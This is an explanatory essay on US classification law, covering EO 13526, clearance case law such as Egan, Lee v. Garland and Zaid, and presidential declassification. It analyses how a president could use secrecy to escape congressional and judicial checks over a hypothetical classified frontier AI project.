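# Presidential control of classified information and the risk of executive capture of a secret AI project

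## How the United States government classifies information

The United States government protects military, diplomatic and intelligence secrets by classifying them, which means formally marking them as harmful to national security if disclosed and letting only authorised people see them. The president writes most of the rules by executive order, a directive to the executive branch that needs no vote in Congress. Those rules could also cover work on frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability at a given time. If the government classified a frontier AI project, who outside the president's chain of command could learn of it, and who could stop it?

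Executive capture is the use of a government program by a president or small group for their own ends, beyond effective control by Congress or the courts. Secrecy alone is not capture, but it can keep people who might object from learning what is happening. American law gives several of them some ability to find out and respond. Congress has a right to be told about many secret activities and controls their funding. Inspectors general, who audit and investigate agencies from the inside, report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. Employees can report wrongdoing, and judges can review some secret government actions. The rules governing these checks change. *Trump exec order pushes White House as gatekeeper between contractors and Congress* (Wakeman, 2026) reported that federal contractors must now disclose requests they receive from Congress and withhold whatever the administration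 deems privileged, or risk losing their contracts.

### Executive Order 13526 and its predecessors

Until 1940 the armed forces decided what to keep secret under their own regulations. That year President Franklin Roosevelt, citing a specific statute as his authority, issued an executive order that let officials protect information about military and naval installations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023), later presidents have cited the Constitution and the laws in general, which leaves them less dependent on Congress, and the Supreme Court encouraged this view of presidential authority in *Navy v. Egan* (1988). In 1997 a commission authorised by Congress found that over the previous fifty years a new order had followed each time a party regained the White House, except under Kennedy, and that some orders flatly reversed the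 policies of the one before.

The current rules are in the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which President Barack Obama signed on December 29, 2009. It revoked a 1995 Clinton order and George W. Bush's amendments to it, and it has broken the old pattern by surviving several changes of party. Staff of the National Security Council, the president's foreign and defence policy body, began an overhaul in June 2022. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises the classification system, recorded in its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) that the talks produced no new policies. ISOO's director still named the 2009 order as the source of the rules in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026), and ISOO's notices through November 4, 2026 announce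 no amendment or replacement. As far as the public record shows, Obama's order still governs in December 2026.

A president can replace the executive order on classification simply by issuing a new one. Congress has legislated on only parts of the system. For example, it requires background checks before most people can see classified material, and it passed a separate statute for nuclear weapons information, known as Restricted Data. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026) urges Congress to write the general rules into law as well. The 1997 commission had already recommended this, to little effect.

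### How a test report becomes secret

To see how classification works, suppose that engineers at an AI company test whether a new model can break into computer networks, and write up the results for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems. This example is realistic. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes a June 2026 executive order that provides for classified AI benchmarks under the NSA. Three days later, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told defence and intelligence officials to draw up standard methods for testing AI "at appropriate classification levels".

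Four conditions must hold before anyone can classify the report under the White House order:

1. The person who classifies it has "original classification authority", the power to declare something secret in the first instance.
2. The government owns the information or controls it, or someone produced it by or for the government.
3. The information falls into one of eight subject categories.
4. The official judges that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

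The second condition matters a great deal for AI. A company that tests its own model, with its own money and for its own purposes, ordinarily produces nothing that the government can classify under this order. If the company ran the same test for the NSA, the results would meet the condition. How much of a frontier AI project a president could make secret therefore depends partly on the government's ties to the company doing the work. The limits are somewhat vague because the order does not define "control".

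The third condition is easy to meet here because one category covers "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", and another covers the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems. But officials may not classify basic research that has no clear relation to national security, and they are supposed to leave information unclassified if they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy.

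The expected damage then sets the level. Confidential is for information whose disclosure could cause damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave" damage. The order does not define "serious" or "exceptionally grave", so one official might classify the hacking results as Secret while another, thinking of power grids, might classify them as Top Secret. If there is significant doubt about the right level, the lower one applies.

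The engineers cannot make this decision themselves. If they believe their report needs classifying, they must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. Original classification authority belongs to the president, the vice president, agency heads and other officials whom the president designates, and the people to whom they delegate it in writing. ISOO counted 1,661 such delegations across 19 agencies in fiscal year 2024, of which 694 allowed classification up to Top Secret. Its inspectors thought many of the holders did not need the authority. At one agency, four people had it and none had made a classification decision in nearly 15 years.

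Most secrets are created through a more routine process called derivative classification. An official with original classification authority approves a guide that lists the elements of a subject and the level each one requires. People without that authority then copy the markings when they write something the guide covers or summarise an existing secret. The last government-wide figures, cited by the Knight First Amendment Institute, are for 2017, when there were 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, or more than 800 to one. ISOO then stopped publishing totals because the agencies' data were so poor. In an AI project, an official who approved one guide could determine in advance the classification of every later test report on the subjects it lists. ISOO examined nine guides in fiscal year 2024 and found eight deficient in some respect.

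The finished report shows its classification level, who classified it, the agency of origin, the reason, and when the secrecy should end. Each portion also has its own marking, so a paragraph that only names the model might be unclassified while the next is Top Secret. Declassification is the decision that information no longer needs protection, and the classifier has to set a date or event for it at the start. If the classifier can't identify an earlier date, the term is 10 years, or up to 25 if the information is sensitive enough, so a report from December 2026 would stay secret until 2036 or as late as 2051. Agencies can obtain exemptions that run longer. ISOO checked 161 classified documents in fiscal year 2024 and found errors or discrepancies in 34% of them, most often a missing list of sources. Information stays classified even if a marking is missing.

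### Who may read it

To read the report, a person needs a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know. A clearance is a finding that a person may be trusted with classified information up to a given level. The need-to-know rule limits a cleared person to the secrets required for an assigned task. A Top Secret clearance therefore does not by itself give access to any particular Top Secret document. For example, an NSA analyst who works on Russian submarines would not be allowed to read the AI report, whatever the analyst's clearance.

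Much of the discretion over who sees classified information lies in deciding who has a need to know. The White House order defines need to know as "a determination within the executive branch" that someone requires the information for a "lawful and authorized governmental function". The word "lawful" formally rules out sharing secrets to further a crime, but the officials who run a project will usually decide what counts as its lawful work and who needs to see it. An agency that produces a classified report can also mark it so that no other agency may pass it on without permission. In a March 2026 notice, ISOO (2026) reminded agencies that their staff may not enter classified information into any AI system with an internet connection.

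Agencies can restrict access further. Intelligence agencies divide their most sensitive material into compartments, each with its own briefing and readers. A special access program is a classified program with a named access list and stricter limits than its classification level requires. If the AI tests became part of one, only the people on its list, who might number a few dozen, could read about them.

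Unless the president authorises others, only the attorney general, the director of national intelligence, the secretaries of Defense, State, Homeland Security and Energy, and the chief deputies of these six officials may create a special access program. They must find that the threat to the information, or its vulnerability, is exceptional, and that the normal rules for its level would not protect it. They are also supposed to keep the number of programs to "an absolute minimum" and review each one every year. ISOO's director has a right of access, but for programs that are "extraordinarily sensitive and vulnerable" the agency head may limit that access to the director alone. Congress hears about special access programs under separate statutes.

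### The ban on hiding wrongdoing, and who enforces it

Suppose that, besides the hacking results, the imaginary report records that officials ran the model on Americans' private messages without legal authority. Section 1.7 of the order forbids classifying information, or keeping it classified, in order to "conceal violations of law, inefficiency, or administrative error", or to prevent embarrassment to a person, organisation or agency.

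The ban depends on purpose, so a critic would have to show that an official classified a page in order to conceal the illegal use. An official who can describe real damage from revealing what the model can do has a legitimate reason to classify the page, even if it also records the illegal use. Portion markings help a little, because the official must justify classifying the paragraph about the messages separately from the paragraph about the model. But the official could still argue that releasing either paragraph would reveal what is in the other.

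Enforcement begins with the people who have access to the information. Under the White House order, authorised holders who think a classification is improper are "encouraged and expected" to challenge it, and agencies must offer them an impartial review and protect them from retribution. But only people with access can use this procedure. In a small special access program, those people are the participants, who may be loyal to the project or implicated in it.

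A challenger who loses can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, on which the National Archives, the national security advisor, the intelligence director's office and the Justice, Defense and State departments each have a seat. The panel is a check on agencies because its declassification decisions bind the whole government and, according to ISOO, only the president can hear an appeal from them. If an agency head does appeal to the president, the information stays classified in the meantime. The panel is also slow. It had more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026, more than half of them filed because an agency had missed its deadline to respond.

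ISOO can inspect agencies, demand reports from them and require an agency to declassify something, though the agency may appeal that demand to the president. The Archivist of the United States appoints ISOO's director, subject to the president's approval. The director reports violations to the head of the agency concerned or to the senior official in charge of its secrecy program, who is supposed to correct them. An agency head who thinks an inspection is too dangerous can ask the president to deny ISOO access, and ISOO cannot inspect until the president answers. The office carried out five on-site inspections in fiscal year 2024, and its reported findings were mostly about training, classification guides and markings. This work is useful, but an office this small is unlikely to find a well-hidden abuse on its own.

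Agencies are responsible for punishing violations of the ban, with penalties that range from a reprimand to dismissal and loss of access to classified information. Nobody can sue to enforce the order, which expressly creates no right enforceable in court against the government. A person who requests records under the Freedom of Information Act can ask a judge whether an agency classified them properly, but has to know enough to make the request.

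These arrangements give some protection against an official who marks a record Secret to hide a mistake, because colleagues, the panel and ISOO all have ways to get it declassified. They give very little protection against a president who wants to hide a record, because the president can overrule the panel, keep ISOO's inspectors out of a program, dismiss the agency heads who impose the penalties, and rewrite the ban itself.

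## Where the president's control over secrets comes from

A president can rewrite the secrecy rules at will because Congress has left most of them to presidents. If presidents make these rules only because Congress has not, a statute could bind them, but it might have no force if the Constitution reserves the subject to the president. Both sides of that argument cite a Supreme Court decision about a labourer at a submarine base.

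### Thomas Egan's clearance

Thomas Egan started work at the Trident Naval Refit Facility in Bremerton, Washington, in November 1981. The base serviced nuclear-armed submarines, so the Navy treated every job there as sensitive. In February 1983 it told Egan that it planned to deny him a security clearance. It cited convictions for assault and for possessing a gun as a felon, two earlier gun convictions that he had left off a form, and his statements about past drinking problems. Egan replied that he had paid his debt to society, that he thought the form did not ask about convictions more than seven years old, and that alcohol had not been a problem for three years. The Navy denied the clearance. It had no job at the base that Egan could do without one, so it dismissed him in July.

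Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an executive agency that reviews dismissals of federal employees. Everyone agreed that he could appeal, but they disagreed about how much the Board could examine. One of its officials ruled for Egan because the Navy had not shown that it reached a reasonable decision about his clearance. The full Board overruled her, a divided appeals court overruled the Board, and the Navy took the case to the Supreme Court.

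The Court ruled for the Navy by five votes to three in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the majority, described the question as the "narrow" one of whether any statute authorised the Board to review the substance of a clearance decision, and concluded that none did. The Board could check whether the Navy had denied the clearance, whether the job required one, whether the Navy had followed the proper procedures, and whether it could have moved Egan to another post. It could not review whether Egan was really a security risk.

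Blackmun reasoned that a clearance decision is a prediction about how someone will behave, possibly under pressure, and that outsiders without security expertise could not sensibly review it. He also saw a conflict between legal standards. Agencies grant a clearance only when doing so is "clearly consistent" with national security, so doubts count against the employee, whereas the Board makes an agency prove its case on the balance of the evidence. Board review of clearances would therefore give the employee the benefit of the doubt, and Blackmun found it very unlikely that Congress had wanted this.

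Justice Byron White, joined in dissent by two other Supreme Court justices, objected that the Navy could now label an employee a security risk based on false allegations, or for reasons with no rational link to national security, and the employee could not demand a hearing on either. White thought this was hard to reconcile with *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), in which a contractor's employee had lost his clearance over alleged Communist sympathies. In that case, the Court had refused to consider whether the Constitution allowed the government to do without full hearings unless the president or Congress had specifically decided to do so.

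White's worry applies to a secret AI project. Suppose a civilian Navy employee who tests the project's models objects to how officials are using them, and the Navy revokes her clearance and dismisses her. On appeal, the Board could confirm that she had lost her clearance and that the Navy had given her notice and a chance to reply. Under *Egan*, it could not decide whether the Navy revoked her clearance because she was untrustworthy or because she had objected. Separate whistleblower protections might help her, but only if her complaint qualifies.

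### A constitutional power, "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise"

Blackmun also wrote that the president's authority to classify information and decide who may see it comes primarily from the constitutional role of commander in chief, and "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant". He later added that courts have traditionally been reluctant to interfere in military and national security affairs "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise".

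Executive branch lawyers have tended to quote the sentence about the Constitution and leave out the qualifier. Attorney General John Ashcroft did so in a 2002 report on leaks, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). In 2003 Peter Keisler of the Justice Department told a Senate committee that the president's power over clearances was "exclusive". Department officials cited *Egan* again in letters to members of Congress in 2005 and 2007. In one of them, Attorney General Michael Mukasey told the Speaker of the House that national security information was subject to the president's constitutional control. The department was using a ruling about a personnel board to tell Congress that it had little say over secrets.

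President Trump took the same position in May 2017, in a statement on signing a spending law. The law required notice to Congress before the Defense Department spent money on a new special access program. Trump wrote that control of classified information came from the Constitution and did not depend on a grant from Congress. He said he expected to give the notice in most cases but might sometimes have to act without it.

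Louis Fisher (2009), a constitutional specialist at the Law Library of Congress, argued in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* that all this rests on a misreading. He went back to the briefs and the oral argument. The Supreme Court had asked the parties only about the Board's authority under statute. The Justice Department wrote in its brief that the case depended on what Congress intended, and its lawyer, Louis Cohen, conceded at oral argument that the Board could review the procedures an agency had followed. In Fisher's view, a power that exists "apart from" any grant by Congress is a power to act when Congress has been silent, not a power to act against a statute. He also noted that the department had described the power as flowing "directly" from the Constitution, while Blackmun wrote "primarily".

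By 2009 more than 180 reported decisions had referred to *Egan*. Fisher found that some judges understood it as a ruling about congressional intent, while others built on the constitutional passage. In 1993 one court held that the usual presumption in favour of judicial review was "entirely inapplicable" to national security. More recently, courts had refused complete deference in *Al-Haramain* and *Horn v. Huddle*, two cases about alleged eavesdropping that FAS names, because Congress had legislated on the subject. The Supreme Court rejected *Al-Haramain*'s reading of the surveillance statute in 2022. Fisher also argued that the broad reading spreads partly because the Justice Department defends presidential power in every such case, while its opponent is usually a dismissed employee whose lawyer has no particular reason to defend the powers of Congress.

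Fisher is right about the holding but goes somewhat too far in treating the constitutional passage as a digression. Blackmun used it to explain why he would not read the Board's general power over dismissals as covering clearances. That reasoning supports requiring Congress to be explicit when it wants someone to review these decisions. It does not support the claim that Congress may not provide for review at all, and the qualifier suggests that it may.

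### What a classification statute could do

The usual test for a conflict between a president and a statute comes from a case about steel. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no authority to do so. Justice Robert Jackson wrote a separate opinion that later courts have adopted as their framework. Jackson sorted presidential acts by what Congress had done:

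- If Congress has authorised the act, the president's power is at its greatest, because it includes everything that Congress can delegate.
- If Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it, the president must rely on independent powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where the two branches may share authority.
- If Congress has forbidden it, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb". The president can prevail only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond the reach of Congress.

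Most of the present classification order belongs in the zone of twilight. Congress has never enacted general rules about what officials may classify, so a president who changes the order isn't defying Congress. If Congress made the order's ban on classifying information to conceal crimes into a statute, and a president then classified records of a secret AI project to hide illegal surveillance, the president's power would be at its lowest ebb. Government lawyers would have to show that the Constitution gives Congress no power over at least this part of the subject, not just that it gives presidents some power over secrets.

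That would be difficult, because the Constitution also lets Congress provide for the common defence, raise armies and make rules for the armed forces. A president would have a better case against a law that dictated who must receive the plans for a battle in progress. Presidents do occasionally win when they act against the will of Congress. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court let the president disregard a passport law because the power to recognise foreign governments belongs to the president alone. The Court has never held that the president has exclusive control of classified information.

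Congress has legislated about secrets several times, most extensively in the Atomic Energy Act. Since 2008, a statute has also barred agencies from giving security clearances to anyone who uses illegal drugs. Another example is the President John F. Kennedy Assassination Records Collection Act, which Congress passed in 1992, four years after *Egan*. J. William Leonard, who directed ISOO under President George W. Bush, cites it in *Judicial Constraint of President’s Security Clearance Authority Affirmed*, an essay for The Steady State, a group of former national security officials.

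The act reversed the ordinary presumption of secrecy. Agencies had to collect their records about the assassination and send them to the National Archives, and the public would see them at once unless there was clear and convincing evidence of a specified harm, such as exposing an intelligence source who still needed protection. The harm also had to outweigh the public's interest in the record. To withhold a record, an agency had to persuade the Assassination Records Review Board, five private citizens whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The Board voted on more than 27,000 records before it closed in 1998.

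Presidents kept final authority over executive branch records, but a president who overruled the Board could not delegate the decision and had to explain it in an unclassified certificate. The act also required all the records to be public by October 2017 unless the president certified that a particular harm justified further delay. Presidents Trump and Biden both issued such certificates, and some files stayed secret until Trump ordered their release in 2025.

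This is fairly strong evidence that Congress can set a standard for secrecy, put outsiders in charge of applying it and impose a deadline, but weaker evidence that it can do so when a president is determined to resist. When President George H. W. Bush signed the act, he wrote that he could still withhold some kinds of information it did not list, because no statute could limit his constitutional authority to protect them. The courts never had to decide whether he was right. The act also dealt with papers about a single event nearly thirty years earlier, and a president would claim military necessity much more forcefully against a law about a working AI project.

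### *Lee v. Garland*

Where Congress has not legislated, critics who lose their clearances have to rely on the Constitution. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, made this much harder in *Lee v. Garland* (2024).

Jason Lee, an American citizen of Chinese ancestry, joined the FBI in 2003. He failed polygraph tests in 2013 and 2014, and the FBI revoked his clearance. Before a third test in 2018, he admitted he had been a source for press articles about what he considered improper polygraph practices at the bureau. He refused to answer further questions about what he had told the press. A Justice Department committee upheld the revocation, and the FBI fired him. Lee sued, alleging discrimination based on race and national origin, and retaliation for protected speech.

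A unanimous panel threw out every claim without deciding whether any were true. Judge Gregory Katsas relied on the political question doctrine, under which courts leave some disputes to the elected branches. He reasoned that the Constitution gives extensive national security powers to Congress and the president but none comparable to judges, and that judges have no workable standard for reviewing a prediction about whether someone can be trusted. Katsas admitted that the question was difficult. Only months after *Egan*, the Supreme Court had said in *Webster v. Doe* that denying a dismissed CIA employee any court to hear constitutional claims would raise a "serious constitutional question." Katsas distinguished that case because it concerned a power that a statute had given to the agency's director, rather than one of the president's own core powers.

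Katsas treated *Egan* as a decision about the Constitution, which Fisher had denied it was. But he kept the qualifier that his ruling applies "where Congress has not restricted" the president's power over clearances. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, reads the ruling as requiring only that Congress speak clearly when it wants to restrict that power. So even the decision the government now relies on most allows Congress to restrict the power by statute.

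Security staff might review the file of the Navy employee who objected to how officials were using the AI models and conclude that her judgement is poor. She might believe the real reason is her criticism, which would violate the First Amendment, but after *Lee*, judges in Washington would not hear that claim. Courts elsewhere are not bound by *Lee*, though they also apply *Egan*. Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the dismissal of a suit by a former Homeland Security worker who said his clearance had stalled in retaliation for complaints of discrimination.

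### The law firms and Mark Zaid

In March and April 2025 President Trump issued executive orders against several law firms that had represented his opponents or causes he disliked. Among other penalties, the orders suspended the security clearances of everyone at each firm, pending a review of whether those clearances served "the national interest". Leonard, who gave expert evidence for the firms, noted that the government had admitted it considered nothing about any individual, including military service. He compared this to suspending the clearances of all Muslims or all registered Democrats.

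Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued. The government argued that *Lee* put clearances beyond judicial review. Four different trial judges in Washington rejected that argument in May and June 2025. They reasoned that *Lee* protects a judgement about whether a particular person can be trusted, and that nobody had made one. In the Susman case, Judge Loren AliKhan held that *Lee* did not cover a blanket revocation "divorced from national security concerns".

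If that reasoning survives, a president would probably have to defend in court a decision to suspend the clearances of all the engineers at a company working on a secret AI project because its executives had criticised the administration.

Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents intelligence officers and other officials, had held a clearance for more than twenty years. In 2019 he advised the whistleblower whose complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine led to Trump's first impeachment. In March 2025 Trump issued a memorandum ordering every agency to revoke the clearances of Zaid and others, including Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton and Letitia James, the attorney general of New York, according to the ACLU of D.C. (2026). The agencies complied without the review that other clearance holders get. The director of national intelligence agreed in an interview that the revocations had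 been "fun".

Judge Amir Ali ordered the government to stop enforcing the memorandum against Zaid on December 23, 2025, in *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025). Ali distinguished the "ends" of a clearance decision from its "means", following *National Federation of Federal Employees v. Greenberg* (1993), in which the D.C. Circuit agreed to consider whether questions put to clearance holders violated their constitutional rights. That court gave the example of a government that searched employees at random, without warrants, to help it decide who should have clearances. Even if the president had complete discretion over the clearances, it reasoned, courts could still review the searches. Ali also cited *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012), in which the same court let an employee sue over colleagues who knowingly passed false information to security officials. He found that Zaid was complaining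 that the government had refused to assess him at all, because of the clients he had represented, and was not asking a judge to decide whether he could be trusted.

Ali found that Zaid would probably succeed on several grounds. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists them as retaliation for protected activity, denial of due process, and interference with his clients' right to choose their lawyer.

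An AI researcher whom a president publicly named and cut off without any review could use the same argument. But it protects only a person's right to an assessment, not a right to keep the clearance. According to Law360, the government told Ali that it would obey his order while it appealed, but left open the possibility that agencies would revoke Zaid's clearance again for new reasons. If they did so after an individual review, Zaid would have to overcome *Lee* to challenge the decision. A president willing to spend a few months on the review process might therefore reach the same result lawfully, or at least without a court being able to rule it unlawful.

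### The appeals

The government appealed all five rulings. In early March 2026 it moved to drop the law-firm appeals, changed its mind a day later, and got the court's permission to continue. The D.C. Circuit's *Public Advisory* (2026) listed the law-firm cases and Zaid's for argument on the morning of May 14.

In the law-firm case, Abhishek Kambli argued for the government that *Lee* settled the matter. Paul Clement, for the firms, replied that *Lee* concerned specific individuals, not the entire staff of several firms, and that the government had not defended the suspensions on their merits. Kambli told the court that judges could not review a revocation whatever the reason for it, even race, religion or a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, as Jared Foretek (2026) reported in *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*. That position goes much further than Cohen's in 1987,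 when he conceded that the Board could at least review an agency's procedures.

The judges, Sri Srinivasan, Cornelia Pillard and Neomi Rao, questioned the government about the orders' use of "national interest" instead of the expected "national security", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges*. A D.C. Circuit panel cannot overrule earlier panels, so these judges must either read *Lee* consistently with *Greenberg* and *Rattigan* or explain why those cases do not apply. The court appears not to have decided either appeal by early December 2026.

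If the court accepts Kambli's argument in full, a president could remove critics from an AI project and announce that their criticism was the reason, and no judge in Washington could review the removal unless Congress had clearly legislated otherwise. If the court upholds the trial judges' rulings, the president would first need security officials to assess each critic.

Even then, an AI project's managers could quietly shut out a critic. All these lawsuits began with the loss of a clearance, but the managers could leave hers in place and decide that she no longer had a need to know, or take her name off the list for a special access program. The law firms and Zaid could point to published orders that more or less stated the president's motives. Someone dropped from a secret list might have no document to show a judge, and might be unable to describe the project in open court. A statute that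 protected critics' clearances would do little for her unless it also covered access lists.

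## How a president declassifies, in full or in part

The president may publish information from a secret project at any time, either in full or only the part that makes the project look good. Someone managers have removed from the project still may not repeat what she learned there.

### The usual steps, and which ones a president can skip

Normally the agency that classified a document decides when to declassify it. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2023) describes several ways this can happen. An official may decide that the information no longer meets the standard for secrecy, or the classification may expire. Any citizen, permanent resident or American organisation can demand a review of a document if they describe it well enough for the agency to find it. If the agency refuses, they can appeal internally and then to the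 interagency panel. The director of national intelligence can declassify intelligence from any agency, but has to consult the head of the agency that produced it.

This consultation matters because a harmless-looking sentence can expose an informant or an intercepted phone line, and sometimes only the agency that obtained the information would notice. In April 2004 President George W. Bush wanted to release an August 2001 briefing warning that Osama bin Laden intended to attack the United States. The director of central intelligence reviewed it, blacked out the names of three foreign intelligence or security services, and declassified the rest in writing.

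Hardly anyone doubts that a president can declassify information, although Obama's order does not list the president among the officials who may, as The Dispatch's *Who Gets to Classify (and Declassify) Government Secrets?* points out. People disagree about whether a president has to follow the declassification procedure, and presidents have sometimes skipped most of it. In August 2019 President Trump tweeted a classified satellite photograph of an explosion at an Iranian launch site and claimed an "absolute right" to do so. The Congressional Research Service counts the tweet as the declassification. By custom presidents consider the agencies' advice, but ignoring it is probably legal, and no agency can veto the decision.

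### Declassifying by tweet, or by thought

The case that comes closest to settling whether a president can also declassify something without telling anyone concerns a covert CIA program to arm Syrian rebels. In July 2017 *The Washington Post* reported that Trump had ended the program. Trump tweeted that the paper had "fabricated the facts on my ending massive, dangerous, and wasteful payments" to the rebels. The next day *The New York Times* requested the CIA's records on the program under the Freedom of Information Act. The CIA replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that it had any. The *Times* sued, arguing in part that the president had declassified the program's existence by mentioning it.

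The newspaper lost by two votes to one in the Second Circuit's *The New York Times, et al., v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2020). Judge John Walker found Trump's tweet too vague, because it did not mention the CIA and might only have been describing what the *Post* had reported. A CIA official had also sworn that nobody had followed any declassification procedure for records of such a program. "Declassification, even by the President, must follow established procedures," Walker wrote, adding that he knew of no authority for the idea that a president could declassify by accident. Chief Judge Robert Katzmann dissented because he thought the tweet could only be an acknowledgement of the payments. The D.C. Circuit later also ruled for the CIA in a case about the same tweet, *Leopold v. CIA*. According to the Justice Department's summary, that court found it unclear whether Trump had acknowledged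 a program.

Walker's sentence about procedures is the strongest judicial statement against silent declassification, but I would not read it as settling the matter.

Walker did not identify the procedures that bind a president, or explain why a president who can rewrite the classification order must obey it in the meantime. Nobody in the case claimed that Trump had intended to declassify anything. Walker also said judges would encroach on the president's authority if they inferred declassification from a president's remarks. His ruling therefore does more to stop outsiders from treating a president's remarks as declassification than to limit what presidents can do.

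Trump's tweets of October 6, 2020 were much less ambiguous. He wrote that he had "fully authorized the total Declassification of any & all documents" about what he called the Russia Hoax, and added "No redactions!", according to The Washington Times (2020). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and BuzzFeed News were already suing for the unredacted text of special counsel Robert Mueller's report on Russian interference in the 2016 election. In that case, the Justice Department told Judge Reggie Walton that the White House had not meant to declassify anything. "It's not the White House that declassifies information, it's the President," Walton replied, according to EPIC (2020), and he ordered the department to find out what Trump had intended.

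Trump's chief of staff, Mark Meadows, asked him about the tweets. In the *Declaration of Mark R. Meadows* (2020), Meadows swore that they "were not self-executing declassification orders" and referred only to the attorney general's existing permission to declassify documents. According to BuzzFeed News' *Trump's Promise To Declassify Russia Documents Wasn't Binding*, Walton accepted this but complained that a president's words on such a subject "should be artfully spoken". Trump was therefore able to deny in court the full declassification he had announced to the public.

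Two years later, in August 2022, the FBI searched Trump's Florida home, Mar-a-Lago, and seized about a hundred documents with classification markings. His aides said he had given a "standing order" that declassified whatever he took home. Trump told Fox News that a president could declassify something just by saying so, or even "by thinking about" it, according to KVIA's *Why an appeals court says Trump’s claims he declassified the Mar-a-Lago documents*.

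In September 2022, the Eleventh Circuit's ruling in *Trump v US* let investigators resume using the documents. The judges found no evidence that Trump had declassified any of them, and noted that his lawyers had resisted providing such evidence. They called the declassification argument a "red herring", at least for the purposes of that ruling, because declassifying a government document would not make it Trump's personal property. They did not decide how a president declassifies, and the prosecution that followed ended without a trial.

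One practical objection to declassification by thought is that people rely on a document's classification marking to know how to handle it. If a president merely thinks that the document is no longer secret, every copy keeps its marking and everyone with access must go on guarding it. The president could also claim, after a leak, to have declassified the document beforehand. David Laufman, who once ran the Justice Department section that handles such cases, told The Dispatch that officials would have recorded a decision that significant at the time. A president can probably declassify without paperwork, but should at least have to tell someone. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the question.

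### Showing a secret to one person

A president can also share a secret without declassifying it. In May 2017, according to press reports, Trump told Russia's foreign minister and ambassador about an Islamic State plot, using intelligence that an ally had supplied. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Permit Access to National Security Information* (2017) concluded that a president more likely than not has this authority. One statute makes it a crime to give communications intelligence to an "unauthorized person", meaning someone whom neither the president nor a designated agency head has authorised to receive it. Another forbids government employees to pass secrets to foreign governments unless the president or their agency head approves.

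Such a disclosure does not allow anyone else to share the information. An intelligence analyst who gave a reporter the facts that Trump gave the Russians could still have gone to prison. A president could likewise brief a friendly foreign leader or a favoured executive on a secret AI project without informing the public or most of Congress. The Congressional Research Service based its conclusion on the president's responsibility to advance national security, so the argument would be weaker if a president shared secrets for private gain.

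### Releasing only the helpful part

Selective declassification means releasing secrets that support a position and withholding those that undermine it. It works as a political tool because the people best able to correct the record are those with access to the withheld information, and they risk up to ten years in prison under the Espionage Act if they disclose it unlawfully. In 1974, William Moorhead, who chaired a House subcommittee on government information, complained about a double standard. The government had prosecuted Daniel Ellsberg over the leak of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, while senior officials used "instant declassification" for information they wanted in the press.

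Congress can respond by publishing classified information itself. Either intelligence committee can vote to do so, and if the president objects within five days, the full chamber can decide. But this needs a majority, which a president's opponents may not have. As of early 2023, the House appeared to have used its procedure only once, in 2018, when Republicans on its intelligence committee voted to release a memorandum criticising the FBI's surveillance in the Russia investigation. Trump declassified it. A week later he declined to declassify the Democrats' reply unless they accepted deletions proposed by the Justice Department. A redacted version came out later that month, after the Republican account had been public for about three weeks.

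The 2003 disclosures about Iraq went further, because the president kept the declassification secret. In October 2002 the intelligence agencies had jointly assessed Iraq's weapons programs in a National Intelligence Estimate. The CIA had also sent former ambassador Joseph Wilson to Niger to check a report that Iraq had sought uranium there. On July 6, 2003, after the invasion, Wilson wrote in *The New York Times* that the Bush administration had twisted the intelligence.

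Vice President Dick Cheney wanted his chief of staff, Lewis Libby, to rebut Wilson by describing the estimate to Judith Miller, a *New York Times* reporter. Libby first objected that it was classified. He later testified that Cheney told him Bush had authorised the disclosure, and that Cheney's lawyer, David Addington, advised that a president's permission to publish a document amounted to declassifying it. Aftergood (2006), in *Bush Authorized Disclosure of NIE to NY Times’ Miller*, drew this account from a court filing in Libby's prosecution.

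Libby met Miller at a Washington hotel on July 8. He understood his instructions were to tell her some of the estimate's key judgements, and to say that it described Iraq as "vigorously trying to procure" uranium. Prosecutors at first called the uranium statement a key judgement, meaning one of the agencies' main conclusions, but special counsel Patrick Fitzgerald (2006) withdrew that description in a letter to the judge. The State Department's intelligence bureau also dissented in the estimate, because it considered the reports about African uranium highly dubious. Someone who heard only the sentence about vigorous procurement would have thought the agencies more confident and more united than they were.

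Libby testified that, as far as he knew, only he, Bush and Cheney were aware of the declassification. Over the following days, cabinet-level officials worked on declassifying the same estimate without knowing that Bush had already approved releasing parts of it. Libby also asked Miller to attribute his remarks about Wilson to a "former Hill staffer", which would have made the White House's role hard for readers to discover.

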